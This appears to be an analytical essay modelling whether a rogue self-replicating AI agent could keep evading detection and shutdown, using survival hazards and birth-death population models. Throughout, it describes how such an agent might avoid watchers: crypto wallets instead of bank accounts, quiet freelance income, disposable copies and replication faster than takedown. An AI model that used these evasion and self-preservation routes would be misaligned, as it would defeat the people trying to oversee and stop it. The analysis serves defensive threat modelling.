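# Evading detection and shutdown as a lasting requirement of rogue AI replication

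## What a replicating AI agent needs, and who could stop it

Rogue replication is a hypothetical event in which an AI agent makes and runs copies of itself with no person or organisation in control of them. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. It can browse the web, write and run code, rent a server or make a payment, often through a long series of steps that no person approves individually. Because the agent is software, another computer can run an equally capable copy. Governments and AI companies have taken the possibility seriously enough to test for it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) counts self-replication among the abilities a system would need to evade human control. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies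 tracked autonomous replication as a capability that would require safeguards.

To survive outside human control, an AI agent would have to obtain its own model, find and pay for computers to run it on, copy itself, and go unnoticed, or at least unstopped. It could finish most of these tasks, but it would have to keep evading detection or shutdown for as long as it existed. Anyone who assumes that each requirement only has to be met once may therefore overestimate the agent's chances of lasting for years.

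Whether replication is "rogue" depends on who controls the copies, regardless of who started the copying. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* separates self-replicating agents that people release on purpose, as they release computer worms, from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. Either kind could end up under nobody's control. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that earn the money they need to run and that a developer might start and then leave alone. A developer who can empty a wallet shared by all the copies can still cut off their funds, so the replication is not yet fully rogue. Nobody can do this once each copy holds its own wallet.

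### The 2023 definition and what it left out

Discussions of what a replicating agent needs usually start with *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a report from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and was formerly called ARC Evals. The report uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, for a cluster of abilities. A system has ARA to the extent that it can do four things without help: make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime; turn money or other resources into more computing power; install its own weights and scaffolding on new machines and improve itself; and recognise when a strategy has failed and try another. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, and the scaffolding is the surrounding program that turns the model's text into actions.

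Kinniment and colleagues deliberately did not require that the system be able to escape from its developer with the weights, because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative if somebody leaked or stole the weights. Their list also omits evading people who are trying to find the agent and switch it off. The fourth ability covers a little of this, since an agent that loses one server and rents another has adapted. Yet the danger they describe is what such a system might accomplish "with years of runtime and thousands or millions of copies". To grow that large and last that long, the population would have had to survive many people's attempts to shut it down.

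Anthropic's early version of the idea went further and assumed that no one would try to stop the model. Its test, as quoted in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), was whether a model could make progress towards, among other things, surviving "in the absence of human intervention to stop the model".

Leaving out evasion of detection and shutdown is defensible, and even cautious, for Kinniment and colleagues' purpose. A developer who wants early warning should prefer a threshold that is too easy to reach, and dropping a requirement makes it easier. But the omission makes the list misleading for estimating how long a rogue population would last, because evasion is the requirement that depends on time.

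Most later accounts again include evading detection and shutdown as a requirement. The UK AI Security Institute wrote that real-world self-replication would take several actions in sequence "while remaining undetected". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned survey of the evidence, treats persistence, the ability to keep operating despite attempts at shutdown, as a separate capability. It adds that loss of control would require a system to combine several capabilities over extended periods and in real environments. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), however, defines self-replication as deploying a full working replica (weights, application code and the software environment in which they run) on other machines without human supervision. It mentions evading detection only as a more worrying thing that the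 agent might also do. That definition suits an experiment, which ends when the copy starts up, but outside a laboratory the copy would then have to avoid being detected and shut down.

### Five requirements and how long each one lasts

Together these accounts give five requirements. Each is a conjunct, one of several conditions that must all hold for an outcome to occur.

| Requirement | To get started | To keep going |
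|---|---|---|
| Weights | Obtain one usable set of the model's files | Keep a stored set somewhere |
| Computing power | Gain the use of a first machine able to run the model | Renew or replace machines |
| Money | Find a first source of income | Cover the costs of every billing period |
| Copying | Install one working copy on another machine | Repeat as machines drop out |
| Staying undetected and running | Nothing to complete | Hold at every moment |

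Obtaining the weights is the clearest example of a one-off step, meaning one that has to succeed only once. For some agents this is very easy, because companies publish the weights of many capable models for anyone to download. The UK AI Security Institute, citing outside data, put these open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025. Getting a first copy running on a machine that nobody supervises is another one-off step. Such steps can make successful replication improbable, but their effect doesn't depend on how long the agent must keep running. An agent with an even chance at each of four independent one-off steps completes all four one time in sixteen, whether it then runs for a day or a decade.

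A replicating agent has to pay its bills repeatedly. Qu and colleagues write this condition as E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, and C is its operating cost over the same period. The cost has five parts: running the model, paying for outside tools, renting servers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. An agent that falls short for long enough loses its machines. But the condition concerns an average, and Qu and colleagues expect such an agent to hold reserves against bad luck, so a poor week followed by a good one would do no lasting damage.

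Some writers think an agent could recover from running out of money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents that outlive their owners, describes agents whose identity and funds are recorded on a public blockchain, a shared record that thousands of independent computers maintain. According to the paper, such an agent "does not die; it only goes bankrupt", and anyone with a little spare money can revive it. The records do seem likely to survive, but the model can't run until someone pays the owner of the processors it needs. Still, the example shows that an agent can fail at a recurring step, wait and try again.

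The requirement in the last row of the table allows no such second attempt. It is a persistent conjunct, a condition that must hold at every moment of the period in question, such as that nobody has shut the agent down. An agent can save money for a bad month, but a year of successful hiding doesn't make up for being discovered in the thirteenth month. A small weekly chance of discovery can therefore add up to a large one over several years.

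That row combines two conditions, avoiding detection and avoiding shutdown. An agent survives as long as it keeps running. Staying undetected is probably the best way to do that, but an agent that everybody knew about and nobody could switch off would also survive. How much an agent needs to hide therefore depends on who might notice it and what has to happen between noticing it and stopping it.

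### The watchers

Nobody has the job of looking for rogue AI agents across the whole internet. Several kinds of organisation would come across traces of one during other work, and each would see a different part of its activity.

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, are the closest to a replicating agent. They know the name and payment details a customer gave, the number and type of machines rented, and how much data flows in and out and to which addresses. An identity that fails verification or a sudden order for expensive processors may draw their attention. But they do not usually look inside a customer's machines, and a language model running there resembles those that many legitimate customers run.

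Abuse teams at hosting companies, email services and similar firms rely on complaints from victims who received a fraudulent message or found an intruder on a network, and traced it to an address the firm controls. What these teams learn about an agent therefore depends heavily on how it makes money. Kinniment and colleagues mention two sources of income, cybercrime and freelance work. Cybercrime leads to complaints from victims, but an agent that does competent freelance work may give its clients no reason to complain.

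Banks and payment firms can see who pays whom, how much, how often, and under what name. Most countries legally require them to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent is not a natural person and would have great trouble opening an ordinary account. They expect it to rely instead on cryptocurrency, where whoever holds the key controls the funds and no one can disable a wallet the way a bank freezes an account. This would avoid monitoring by banks, but the agent would still need suppliers who accept cryptocurrency, and those suppliers keep their own records. Many blockchains also publish every transfer, although without names.

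Law enforcement agencies see very little at first, but they can later require firms to hand over records and compare them. A hosting company has no record of a customer's income, and the payment firm that handles the income has no record of the machines, but an investigator with both firms' records may find that they describe the same customer. What the police can then order firms to do varies by country.

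The company that built the model is the best-informed observer of an agent that sends its requests to a model on the company's own servers, as the test agents of Kinniment and colleagues did. The company can inspect those requests and refuse them. Replication in the full sense begins when a copy runs on its own set of the weights, and the developer then receives no requests to inspect or refuse.

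### From noticing to stopping

Much can happen between the first suspicion of a rogue agent and its shutdown. In a hypothetical case, three copies of an agent run on rented servers, two at a hosting company called Alder and one at another called Birch, and pay the rent by selling translations online. An employee at a payment firm notices that one seller delivers work in eleven languages at all hours, and reports the account.

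That counts as detection because someone who can act, or alert those who can, has noticed the activity and finds it suspicious. The employee doesn't need to realize that an AI agent is involved, and would more likely suspect money laundering. If a technician at Alder had seen heavy traffic and thought nothing of it, that would not have been detection.

Attribution means working out what the activity is, who or what is behind it and where it runs. In the example, investigators obtain the account's payment records, trace the rent payments to Alder, and establish that the translator does not exist and that no one is directing the work. They do not yet know about Birch, so their attribution is incomplete.

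Shutdown means stopping copies from running. Alder closes the account and two copies stop, but the shutdown is partial because the copy at Birch continues to run. It would be complete if no copy survived anywhere.

Events need not follow this order. Alder might have closed the account in the first week over a doubtful identity document and never learned what it had been hosting, which would be detection and a partial shutdown with no attribution. Investigators might trace all three copies and find that Birch operates in a country whose authorities do not respond to their requests. An unpaid invoice could stop a copy that nobody suspected. So how often watchers detect hidden activity does not by itself show how often they end it, which is what the agent's prospects depend on.

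### One copy or a lineage

In the example, one of the three copies is still running. Whether the agent has survived depends on whether we count individual copies or the lineage, which is all the copies descended from one agent. The lineage survives as long as any copy runs.

Qu and colleagues build this distinction into a scale of four levels. At the first, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computing power and can easily stop the agent by ending the program or withdrawing its credentials. At the second, the agent pays its own costs but remains tied to one host, so whoever switches off that host stops it, however much money it has. At the third, it can set up new copies elsewhere and transfer its memory and keys to them, so losing any single machine doesn't stop it. At the fourth, it can also revise its own methods as platforms change their defences. From the third level on, persistence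 is a property of the lineage of copies, and Qu and colleagues expect a lineage to last in practice if it gains copies faster than others take them down.

This changes the lasting requirement itself. A lineage needs at least one copy running at every moment, which is a far weaker condition than keeping one particular copy running throughout. If the copy at Birch starts two more next week, the lineage will be back to three copies, and the investigators' work will have cost it a few days' income.

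But replication also gives each watcher more to detect, because every new copy needs a machine and someone to pay for it, and may need a new identity. The copies also have the same weights and probably similar habits, so an investigator who has learned to recognise one has learned something about the rest. How far these drawbacks offset the benefits of replication is an empirical question that can't be settled by the definition of a lineage.

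On one view, an agent that must constantly avoid shutdown is unlikely to survive for years, because its risk of being shut down accumulates. On the other, a population of copies can survive any number of discoveries if it replaces lost copies quickly enough. The views differ mainly on whether a discovery leads to the loss of one copy or most of them, and on how often those who discover a copy manage to stop it.

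## The case that continuous hiding makes long survival unlikely

The case against long survival is that a small risk of shutdown accumulates over time. The simplest version considers a single agent with no backup copies. Catching the agent here means finding it and shutting it down completely, so an employee who notices something odd but does nothing has not caught it.

### How a small weekly risk accumulates

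The hazard is the chance that someone catches the agent in the next short period, given that nobody has caught it so far. Suppose it is 5% a week. The agent then has a 95% chance of getting through the first week. To get through two weeks it must get through the first and then the second, which has a chance of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Every further week multiplies the result by 0.95 again. If the hazard is h in every period, the survival probability after n periods, meaning the chance that the agent is still running, is

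(1 − h)^n

For h = 0.05 and n = 52 this comes to 7%. After a second year it is about 0.5%.

A real hazard would vary. An agent is probably in more danger in a week when it opens new accounts than in a week when it only does paid work for existing clients. The survival probability is then the product of the different weekly chances, (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃) and so on. Treating time as continuous gives a formula for every such pattern. In a very short time dt, someone catches the agent with probability h(t)dt, where h(t) is now a rate per week. The survival probability S(t) therefore shrinks by S(t)h(t)dt, and solving for S(t) gives

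S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

The integral is the cumulative hazard, the total risk the agent has run up to time t. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, uses the same form for the chance that an AI agent completes a long task. Because a hazard can't be negative, the cumulative hazard never shrinks, though it stops growing while the hazard is zero.

If the hazard is constant, the agent has a half-life, the period it has a 50% chance of surviving. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to AI agents' failures on tasks of different lengths, most of them in software and research engineering. One of Ord's rules of thumb is that "if you double the task duration, you square the success probability". The rule holds for anything with a constant risk of ending, though Ord was not writing about detection. At a hazard of 5% a week, the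 half-life is about 13.5 weeks. An agent that has lasted 40 weeks has a 50% chance of lasting another 13.5, the same as on its first day.

The chance of surviving depends on the hazard and the period together:

| Weekly hazard | 3 weeks | 13 weeks | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 94% | 77% | 46% |
| 1% | 97% | 88% | 59% | 21% |
| 2.5% | 93% | 72% | 27% | 2% |
| 5% | 86% | 51% | 7% | 0.03% |

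The four hazards give similar odds of survival over three weeks but very different odds over three years. An agent needs a weekly hazard of about 1.3% for even odds of lasting a year, and about 0.13%, or one in 750, for even odds of lasting ten years.

### Adding the steps that need to succeed only once

Suppose the agent must first complete five one-off steps to get started, each with a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. Its chance of completing all five is 0.9^5, or 59%. Multiplying this by the 7% chance of then hiding for a year at a 5% weekly hazard gives about a 4% chance of doing both.

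These inputs are invented, and the 4% is not a forecast, but the example shows that halving the weekly hazard helps the agent far more than making the five steps certain. If one step becomes certain, perhaps because a company publishes the weights, the overall chance rises only from about 4% to 4.6%. If all five become certain, it rises to 7%. Halving the weekly hazard to 2.5% raises it to about 16%. Making one step certain multiplies the agent's chances by 1.11 however long it must survive, while halving the hazard multiplies them by nearly 4 over one year and by about 15 over two.

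This is the weakest-link argument. An agent's chance of meeting several requirements can't exceed its chance of meeting the least likely one, so it can't be more likely to get started and then stay hidden for a year than to stay hidden for a year. Which requirement is least likely depends on the period. In the example, the agent's chance of staying hidden is higher than its chance of completing any one-off step for the first two weeks. By the end of the third week it is lower than the chance of completing any single step, and by the end of the eleventh it is lower than the chance of completing all five. A steady hazard will eventually make hiding the least likely requirement, whatever the other numbers are.

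The least likely step limits the overall chance of survival even if the steps are not independent. If agents that get started have a 7% chance of then hiding for a year, the overall chance can't exceed 7%, however the earlier steps are related. The common objection about independence applies instead to multiplying separately estimated chances. That tends to give too low a result, because an agent skilled enough to rent a server under a false name is probably good at hiding too.

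The objection does have some force against the 5% figure itself. The relevant hazard is the one facing agents that have completed all the one-off steps. Those agents are likely to be more capable than average, so an estimate based on how easily people catch clumsy agents would be too high for them.

The result depends so heavily on the hazard that an error in the hazard matters more than any other, and it could lead to underestimating how likely rogue agents are to survive. If the hazard is 1.3% a week rather than 5%, the chance of hiding for a year is 50% rather than 7%. Those two hazards would be hard to tell apart by observation. An agent would survive eight weeks about two times in three at the higher hazard and about nine times in ten at the lower one, so seeing a single agent survive for two months would give an observer very little evidence about which hazard it faced.

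### More watchers, more risk

An agent has to escape everyone who might catch it. Suppose that in any month a cloud provider has a 4% chance of catching it, a payment firm 3%, and the police 1%, and that these chances are independent. The agent's chance of getting through the month is 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.99, or 92%. Its chance of surviving twelve months is 38%.

None of the three watchers is very dangerous alone. The agent would have a 61% chance of lasting a year against only the cloud provider, 69% against only the payment firm and 89% against only the police. Together, they pose a monthly hazard of 7.8%, slightly less than the sum of their separate hazards of 4%, 3% and 1%. In the continuous formula, the separate rates add exactly. Escaping the police entirely would raise the agent's one-year chance of survival from 38% to only 43%. Even escaping the cloud provider instead would raise it to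 only 62%.

The calculation underestimates the agent's chance of survival if the watchers tend to notice the same things. In the extreme case, the payment firm and the police would catch it only in months when the cloud provider would have caught it anyway, and its chance of lasting a year would be 61%. But watchers can also help each other by comparing records, which raises the combined hazard above the figure calculated from their separate hazards.

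This kind of calculation is easy to misuse. If twenty watchers each have a 1% chance a month of catching the agent, it has only a 9% chance of lasting a year. Anyone can list twenty organisations that might come across a rogue agent, but most of them would not be looking for one. A watcher adds to the danger only to the extent that it examines the relevant records, notices something suspicious and acts on it.

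### Why one-off steps allow retries

An agent that fails at a one-off step can often try again. If one hosting company rejects its application, it can apply to another. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the agent has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

The longer an agent has to hide, the less likely it is to stay hidden throughout. An agent with a 97% chance of staying hidden in each of ten weeks has only a 74% chance of staying hidden for all ten. Unlike a one-off step, which needs only one success, hiding has to continue, and a complete shutdown leaves no agent to try again. Somebody might later start a new agent from the same published weights, but that agent would begin at the first step and face its own risk of being caught.

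Ord argues that an agent's success rate falls exponentially with a task's length if the task is a long chain of subtasks and the agent can't repair a mistake, because failing any subtask then fails the whole task. The success rate of the humans in Ord's data fell more slowly. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, although mixing the results of people with different abilities could produce the same pattern. A rogue agent can likewise recover from some setbacks, but not from a complete shutdown.

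However, the 97% figure overstates the agent's chances for two reasons. First, attempts are often not independent. An agent that can't pass an identity check today will probably fail the same check tomorrow. Zhao cites some evidence of this from Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR data on AI agents that attempted the same task several times. In 83% of cases, the agent's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. In the extreme case, where 30% of agents always succeed at a step and the rest never do, the chance of success is still 30% after ten attempts.

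Second, a failed attempt may itself draw attention. A rejected application, for example, leaves a record of a doubtful customer. If one failure in ten got the agent caught, its chance of completing the step within ten attempts would fall from 97% to about 80%. Retrying the one-off steps therefore raises the agent's risk of being caught, which slightly strengthens the case against long survival.

### Writers who doubt that an escaped agent would last

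The formula is standard mathematics, but people who doubt that rogue agents would last mostly don't use it. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, judged the likelihood of autonomous replication "extremely low in the short to medium term". The essay compares a replicating AI agent with earlier self-spreading programs, particularly computer worms, which break into a machine, copy themselves onto it and repeat the process from there. Worms that spread across the whole internet were common until the 2010s, and some reached a double-digit percentage of the machines on the early internet within hours.

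Rohlf gives several reasons why worms declined. Spreading became harder because software was more difficult to exploit, companies fixed known flaws sooner, and the machines on the internet became less alike, so a single flaw gave access to fewer of them. Defenders also got better at detecting worms and organised to neutralise outbreaks as they happened. Attackers came to prefer stealth, because a worm that repeats the same behaviour on many machines is easy to notice. Criminals and spies found it more valuable to use a newly discovered flaw quietly against chosen targets than to use it in a worm.

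The second group of reasons gives limited support to the view that continuous hiding is a serious burden. Rohlf adds that nothing has made worms impossible, and names Stuxnet, NotPetya and WannaCry as later examples. Worms of that period also followed fixed instructions, whereas an AI agent could change its behaviour when defenders learned to recognise it.

Rohlf considers replication unlikely mainly because getting started is difficult. The essay describes the secure environments in which developers run agents and argues that no model of the time could find and exploit software flaws well enough to take control of other machines. This premise is out of date. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, reports that AI systems have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own containment. Its running example is the 2026 attack by a swarm of AI agents on Hugging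 Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sourbut still classes full escape as hypothetical. Doubts about one-off steps have thus weakened quickly as models have improved, but the case from continuous hiding doesn't depend on those doubts, because it would apply even to an agent that was certain to get started.

Rohlf also argues in the essay that legitimate work, such as writing or software development, would probably earn an agent enough to keep renting computers, but probably not enough to train new models. Cybercrime could pay far more, with Rohlf putting the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, but it would also be likely to attract police and security researchers. An agent that stays small can therefore keep its hazard low, but one trying to become more powerful has a strong reason to take up the activities most likely to expose it.

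Some participants in online forum discussions of escaped AI models have similarly argued that an agent becomes harder to hide as it grows. It would constantly have to evade people trying to find it and shut it down, and it would leave more traces as it bought more computing power and did more work. An agent spending millions of dollars would have to deceive the police and everyone it dealt with for as long as it operated. If it rented all its machines from one provider, that provider could shut it down by closing its account. Others in these discussions doubt that a provider would close the account of a customer who pays on time and breaks no law.

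If the critics are right about size, the hazard rises as the agent grows, so a constant 5% a week understates the danger to an ambitious agent. Rohlf also expects AI to help defenders much more than attackers, which would raise the hazard further. Neither claim comes with a measurement, but both are reasons to expect a hazard high enough to matter, and the formula shows how such a hazard would lower the chance of long survival.

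### How far the conclusion depends on the assumptions

The case assumes that the agent needs to last for a long time, faces a known hazard and has no other copies to fall back on. Relaxing some of these assumptions changes the result much more than relaxing others.

Accumulating risk matters much less for an agent with a short-term aim. If it needs three weeks, a 5% weekly risk of being caught adds up to only 14%. So even if a rogue agent is unlikely to last for years, it could still carry out a single large theft or a burst of attacks. The early worms that Rohlf describes spread within hours. But the danger that Kinniment and colleagues had in mind, a population with years of running time, does require a long period of hiding.

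The 14% figure also depends on the agent behaving during its three weeks as it would during the first three weeks of a much longer stay. The equivalent condition for tasks, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption, is that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps when they are the whole task. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two openly available reasoning models. The models became less accurate on the same opening steps when they had to carry out twice as many steps in total. Hiding is very different from solving a problem, but the assumption may well fail there too. It would probably fail in the other direction, with the opening weeks riskier in a short stay, because an agent in a hurry has less reason to be careful. If haste tripled its weekly hazard to 15%, its risk over three weeks would be 39%, which is still far lower than its risk over a year at 5%.

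Uncertainty about the hazard can greatly raise the estimated chance of survival. Suppose we think an agent is equally likely to face a weekly hazard of 0.5% or 9.5%. Its chance of lasting a year is 77% at the lower hazard and less than 1% at the higher one, for an average of 39%. If we instead put the average hazard of 5% into the formula, we get only 7%. Including the five one-off steps, the overall chance is about 23%, compared with about 4% using the average hazard.

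The group's survival rate is an average over agents with different hazards. Agents with a high hazard soon drop out, so nearly all the survivors after a year are agents whose hazard was low from the beginning. The group's weekly rate of loss falls from 5% to about 0.6%, and an observer who saw only that figure might conclude that agents become safer with age, even though no agent's hazard had changed.

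The same difficulty has arisen in research on how AI agents fail at tasks. Ord pointed out in 2025 that averaging over easy and hard tasks would make a constant hazard look like a falling one. A year later, in a passage that Zhao quotes, Ord abandoned the constant-hazard hypothesis and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao replies that success rates alone can't support this conclusion. Many curves that seem to show a falling hazard could equally come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, and some could even come from tasks with rising hazards. Records of how long rogue agents lasted, if there ever were any, would be ambiguous in the same way, so we would need other evidence to tell whether the hazard facing a single hidden operation changes with time.

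This kind of uncertainty delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. In the example with two possible hazards, the agent's chance of surviving for ten years is about 4%, because even a 0.5% weekly risk accumulates. The agent has good prospects over decades only if there is a reasonable chance that its hazard is close to zero. The weakest-link argument's conclusion therefore holds over a long enough period if every agent runs an appreciable risk each week. Someone who thinks that some agents might be practically impossible to catch should reject it, and the formula can't be used to show whether they are right.

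The assumption that there is only one agent matters most. If an agent has ten copies, catching one does not end the lineage. If each copy independently faces a 5% weekly risk of shutdown and the agent never makes more, the chance that at least one of the ten is still running is 51% after a year, compared with 7% for a single copy. After two years, the chance for the ten falls to 5%. A fixed stock of copies eventually runs out, so the case for eventual shutdown applies to ten copies or a thousand nearly as well as to one, but it fails if the copies can replace their losses quickly enough.

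## The case that replacing lost copies defeats detection

People who expect a rogue agent to last argue that watchers could catch copy after copy without eliminating the agent, because the remaining copies would keep making new ones. They seldom claim that it would hide perfectly. Qu and colleagues describe agents that treat every machine they run on as disposable.

Few agents could afford to do that. Qu and colleagues expect it to become practical at the third of their four levels, where an agent can set up new copies elsewhere without help, on one condition:

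λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which the agent gets new copies running, and λ_takedown is the rate at which people take copies down.

A new copy replaces a lost one only if it works. Qu and colleagues require each new copy to be able to earn, adapt and reproduce. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) applies population models from biology to AI agents and sets a similar standard. In its model, copying the weights or restarting a system adds to the population only if it produces another active system that can help to add more, so files that merely sit on a hard drive do not replace lost copies.

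### The birth-death model

The condition follows from the birth-death model, which describes populations whose members appear and disappear at random. Suppose each copy produces new working copies at a rate λ per week and is removed at a rate μ per week, independently of the other copies. If μ is 0.10 and λ is 0.15, a copy lasts ten weeks on average and makes an average of λ/μ = 1.5 new copies in that time. Epidemiologists call the same ratio R₀, the average number of people one patient infects early in an outbreak.

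Let q be the chance that the lineage of a single copy eventually dies out. The next thing that happens to the copy is either its removal, with probability μ/(λ + μ), or the creation of a second copy, with probability λ/(λ + μ). Removal ends the lineage. After a second copy appears, the lineage dies out only if the descendants of both copies do, which has a chance of q². So

q = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)]q²

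This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = μ/λ, and the smaller one is the answer. If λ is no greater than μ, the lineage is certain to die out. If λ is greater, its chance of dying out is μ/λ, and for a lineage that starts with n copies it is

(μ/λ)^n

*Cell Population Growth Kinetics in the Presence of Stochastic Heterogeneity* gives the same rule for dividing cells. The power n appears because the population dies out only if every starting copy leaves no surviving descendants. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* applies this reasoning to epidemics, explicitly assuming that the chains of infection started by different patients are independent.

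The table shows the chance that a lineage eventually dies out when watchers remove copies at a rate of 0.10 a week:

| New copies per copy per week | Starting with 1 copy | 3 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.11 | 91% | 75% | 39% |
| 0.15 | 67% | 30% | 2% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |

Meeting the replacement criterion therefore doesn't guarantee survival. At λ = 0.15, a lone copy's lineage still dies out two-thirds of the time, because watchers remove the copy before it has reproduced 40% of the time. An agent that starts with ten copies can survive losing some of them early, and its lineage dies out less than 2% of the time.

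Failing the criterion is not an immediate death sentence either. The chance that one copy's lineage has died out by week t, which *On a fractional linear birth–death process* (2011) gives in an equivalent form, is

μ(1 − e^(−(μ−λ)t)) / (μ − λe^(−(μ−λ)t))

With a replacement rate of λ = 0.09 and a takedown rate of μ = 0.10, a lineage of ten copies will eventually die out, but it has about a 75% chance of surviving for a year and a 23% chance of surviving for three. Ten copies that never reproduced would have only a 5% chance of lasting the year. Replacement slightly below the takedown rate is therefore very useful to an agent whose plan takes a year. Whether replacement exceeds takedown matters more over longer periods. After ten years, the chance of survival is about half a percent at λ = 0.09 and 62% at λ = 0.11.

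The model also reverses one of the conclusions about a single agent. An agent with a constant hazard and no copies is in as much danger in its fortieth week as in its first. By contrast, a lineage that meets the criterion becomes safer the longer it has lasted. *Convergence Rates for the Degree Distribution in a Dynamic Network Model* (2015) includes a formula for the chance that such a population will ever die out, given that it has survived for a time T:

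(μ/λ)e^(−(λ−μ)T)

A lineage that begins with one copy at λ = 0.15 has a 67% chance of eventually dying out, but only a 5% chance if it survives the first year. Surviving lineages have an average of 38 copies by then, though each copy is no better hidden than before. If this is roughly right, watchers have by far their best opportunity in the first few months. About half of all such lineages die out within thirteen weeks, and very few do so after the first year.

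### Limits to growth

These figures assume that nothing slows the population's growth. At λ = 0.15 and μ = 0.10, one copy becomes an average of 13 after a year, 180 after two and 2,400 after three. At some point the copies would run short of customers or processors, or attract more attention than a small group would.

A population that can't grow beyond some limit will eventually die out, even if λ exceeds μ when it is small, because a long enough run of chance losses will happen sooner or later. *Extinction times for a birth-death process with weak competition* (2012) analyses how long this takes when members of the population compete with one another. A simpler model is enough for a rogue agent: copies reproduce at λ = 0.15 until they reach a fixed maximum number, then only replace losses. A lineage that starts at a maximum of ten copies lasts about eight years on average, and one that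 starts at a maximum of twenty lasts about 220 years. A size limit therefore makes eventual shutdown certain, but it takes too long to be reassuring for all except very small populations. A limit of a few copies would help, as would a takedown rate that rises as the population grows.

Crawley and Tanaka add a reason why small populations might do badly. In the simplest version of their model, each agent tries on its own to add more agents. If q now stands for the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ for the average number of agents a success adds, and μ for the share of agents lost during the time an attempt takes, the population grows only if q is greater than μ/κ. Its size makes no difference. But if all N agents work together on one attempt, and a success adds κ agents for every existing one, the chance of success can rise with their number:

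p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the chance that a group of known size, N_ref, succeeds, and β measures how much the agents gain from working together. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time but needs 20% to offset its losses, so it shrinks. With β at 0.035, a group of more than about 463 would grow, even though its agents are individually no more capable. Ecologists call this pattern the strong Allee effect.

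A few escaped copies might die out where several hundred would multiply, so a test on a small group could falsely reassure defenders. But modest improvements in takedown can steeply raise the threshold population needed for growth. If losses in the same example rise by a fifth, the required success rate goes from 20% to 24%, and the threshold goes from 463 to about 2,000. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy and say it does not establish whether any current population is near such a threshold. They also assume that the share of agents lost stays the same at every size, but note that it could rise if larger populations are easier to detect, as the writers who think growth exposes an agent believe. If those writers are right, the threshold is higher than in the example, or there may be no size at which the population grows.

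### Accepting losses

Some analysts who study AI agents able to run long hacking campaigns without human direction distinguish two ways a rogue agent could survive. It could try to stay completely hidden. Or it could treat detection as a routine loss, spreading its activity across many accounts and machines and continually acquiring more as watchers find and block some of them.

The same analysts think that avoiding shutdown would probably take precedence over avoiding detection. An agent might accept being noticed if it could still achieve something important and nobody could trace the activity to its other copies, whereas the shutdown of every copy would end its chances. They add that defenders would have to pick out the activity from legitimate AI work, connect it to particular machines and act before the agent moved elsewhere. This account of what an agent would prefer is plausible, but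 it does not show that the agent could carry out the strategy. The analysts themselves expect that early versions of such agents would probably fail to sustain themselves outside their operators' control.

Segerie and Gédéon (2024) argue in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that a sufficiently capable replicator could never be eradicated. They reason that if a copy costs a dollar an hour to run and can reliably earn more than that, it can pay for further copies, and their number grows exponentially until something limits it. They expect the number to level off, but with enough copies remaining that the agent resembles an endemic virus.

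They then consider how to get rid of the agent. If the model's weights are public, people will have downloaded them and no one can delete every copy. Shutting down the internet would disrupt food supplies to cities. Even restarting every machine at the large cloud providers would not be enough, because individuals could launch the model again or the agent could lie dormant on private computers. They argue that complete eradication would cost far too much, since the agent "only needs to persist in one place to spread again".

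Much of this is convincing about the weights but less so about the agent, since anyone who launched the model again after every copy had stopped would be starting a new lineage. Restarts would still matter, because a complete shutdown might not end the problem. Suppose that λ is 0.09 and μ is 0.10, so every lineage eventually dies out, and that it then takes a year on average for somebody to start another from a single copy. Each lineage lasts about 26 weeks on average, so the agent would be running about a third of the time. That would be a recurring and possibly dangerous nuisance, but not the permanent, growing population that Segerie and Gédéon fear.

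Their conclusion also depends on a condition that contains most of what is in dispute. Segerie and Gédéon put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60% if AI reaches full adaptation, which they take to include hiding successfully and resisting shutdown. An agent that can already do both has met the persistent conjunct by definition. About agents that can adapt only partly, they are much less certain, and they think that early ones would probably be "very dumb" and that society could stop them if they caused enough disruption. In 2024 they guessed that the dangerous kind was between six months and five years away. Anthropic warned in October 2026 that self-replicating AI would arrive soon, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*

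### What each replacement requires

The birth-death model takes the birth rate λ as given, but a real agent would need money, a willing supplier and suitable hardware every time it replaced a copy. If any of these ran short, λ would fall. Watchers can also see all three, so trying to raise λ may also raise the death rate μ.

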